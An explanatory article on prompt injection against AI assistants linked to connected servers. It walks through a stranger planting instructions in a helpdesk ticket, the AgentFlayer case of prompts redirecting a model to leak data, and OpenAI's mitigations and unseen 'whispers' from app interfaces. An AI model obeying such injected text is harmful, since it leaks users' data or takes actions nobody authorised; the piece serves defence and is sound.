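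Prompt injection can happen even when the server isn't malicious. A stranger could send the shop a support ticket that includes instructions for an AI assistant. The helpdesk server retrieves the ticket accurately, but the model may follow the instructions. Verifying who runs the server doesn't prevent this, because the hostile text comes from someone else.

The whitepaper mentions one publicised case, AgentFlayer, which used prompts that could redirect a model to leak sensitive data. OpenAI says its monitors and other tools "can" mitigate such prompts, but it does not promise to stop them.

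OpenAI also trains its models to prioritize trusted instructions over text in documents. It reports that this has measurably increased their resistance to injected instructions, but gives no figure. Separately, it keeps the credentials for connected accounts out of the model's input, so injected text can't simply make the model reveal them.

OpenAI tells administrators that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, written for plugin developers, advises them to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers. A server that issues refunds should therefore itself check the employee's permissions and the refund amount, rather than assume that a person wanted the call the model sent.

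Users can't always see everything that influences the model. A custom app's forms and buttons can send the model short messages that don't appear as turns in the conversation. These messages, which OpenAI calls "whispers", normally carry harmless details, such as which filter the user selected. They can't run actions directly, and OpenAI treats them as untrusted input. Still, a user who rereads the chat to find out why the model proposed a strange action may not find the cause there.

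TechTarget recommends using only official servers from trusted vendors and says that verified servers avoid much of the risk of prompt injection. This is good advice against instructions hidden in tool descriptions, because the vendor controls those descriptions. It is less convincing for instructions in the data, because even an official helpdesk server has to retrieve tickets written by strangers.
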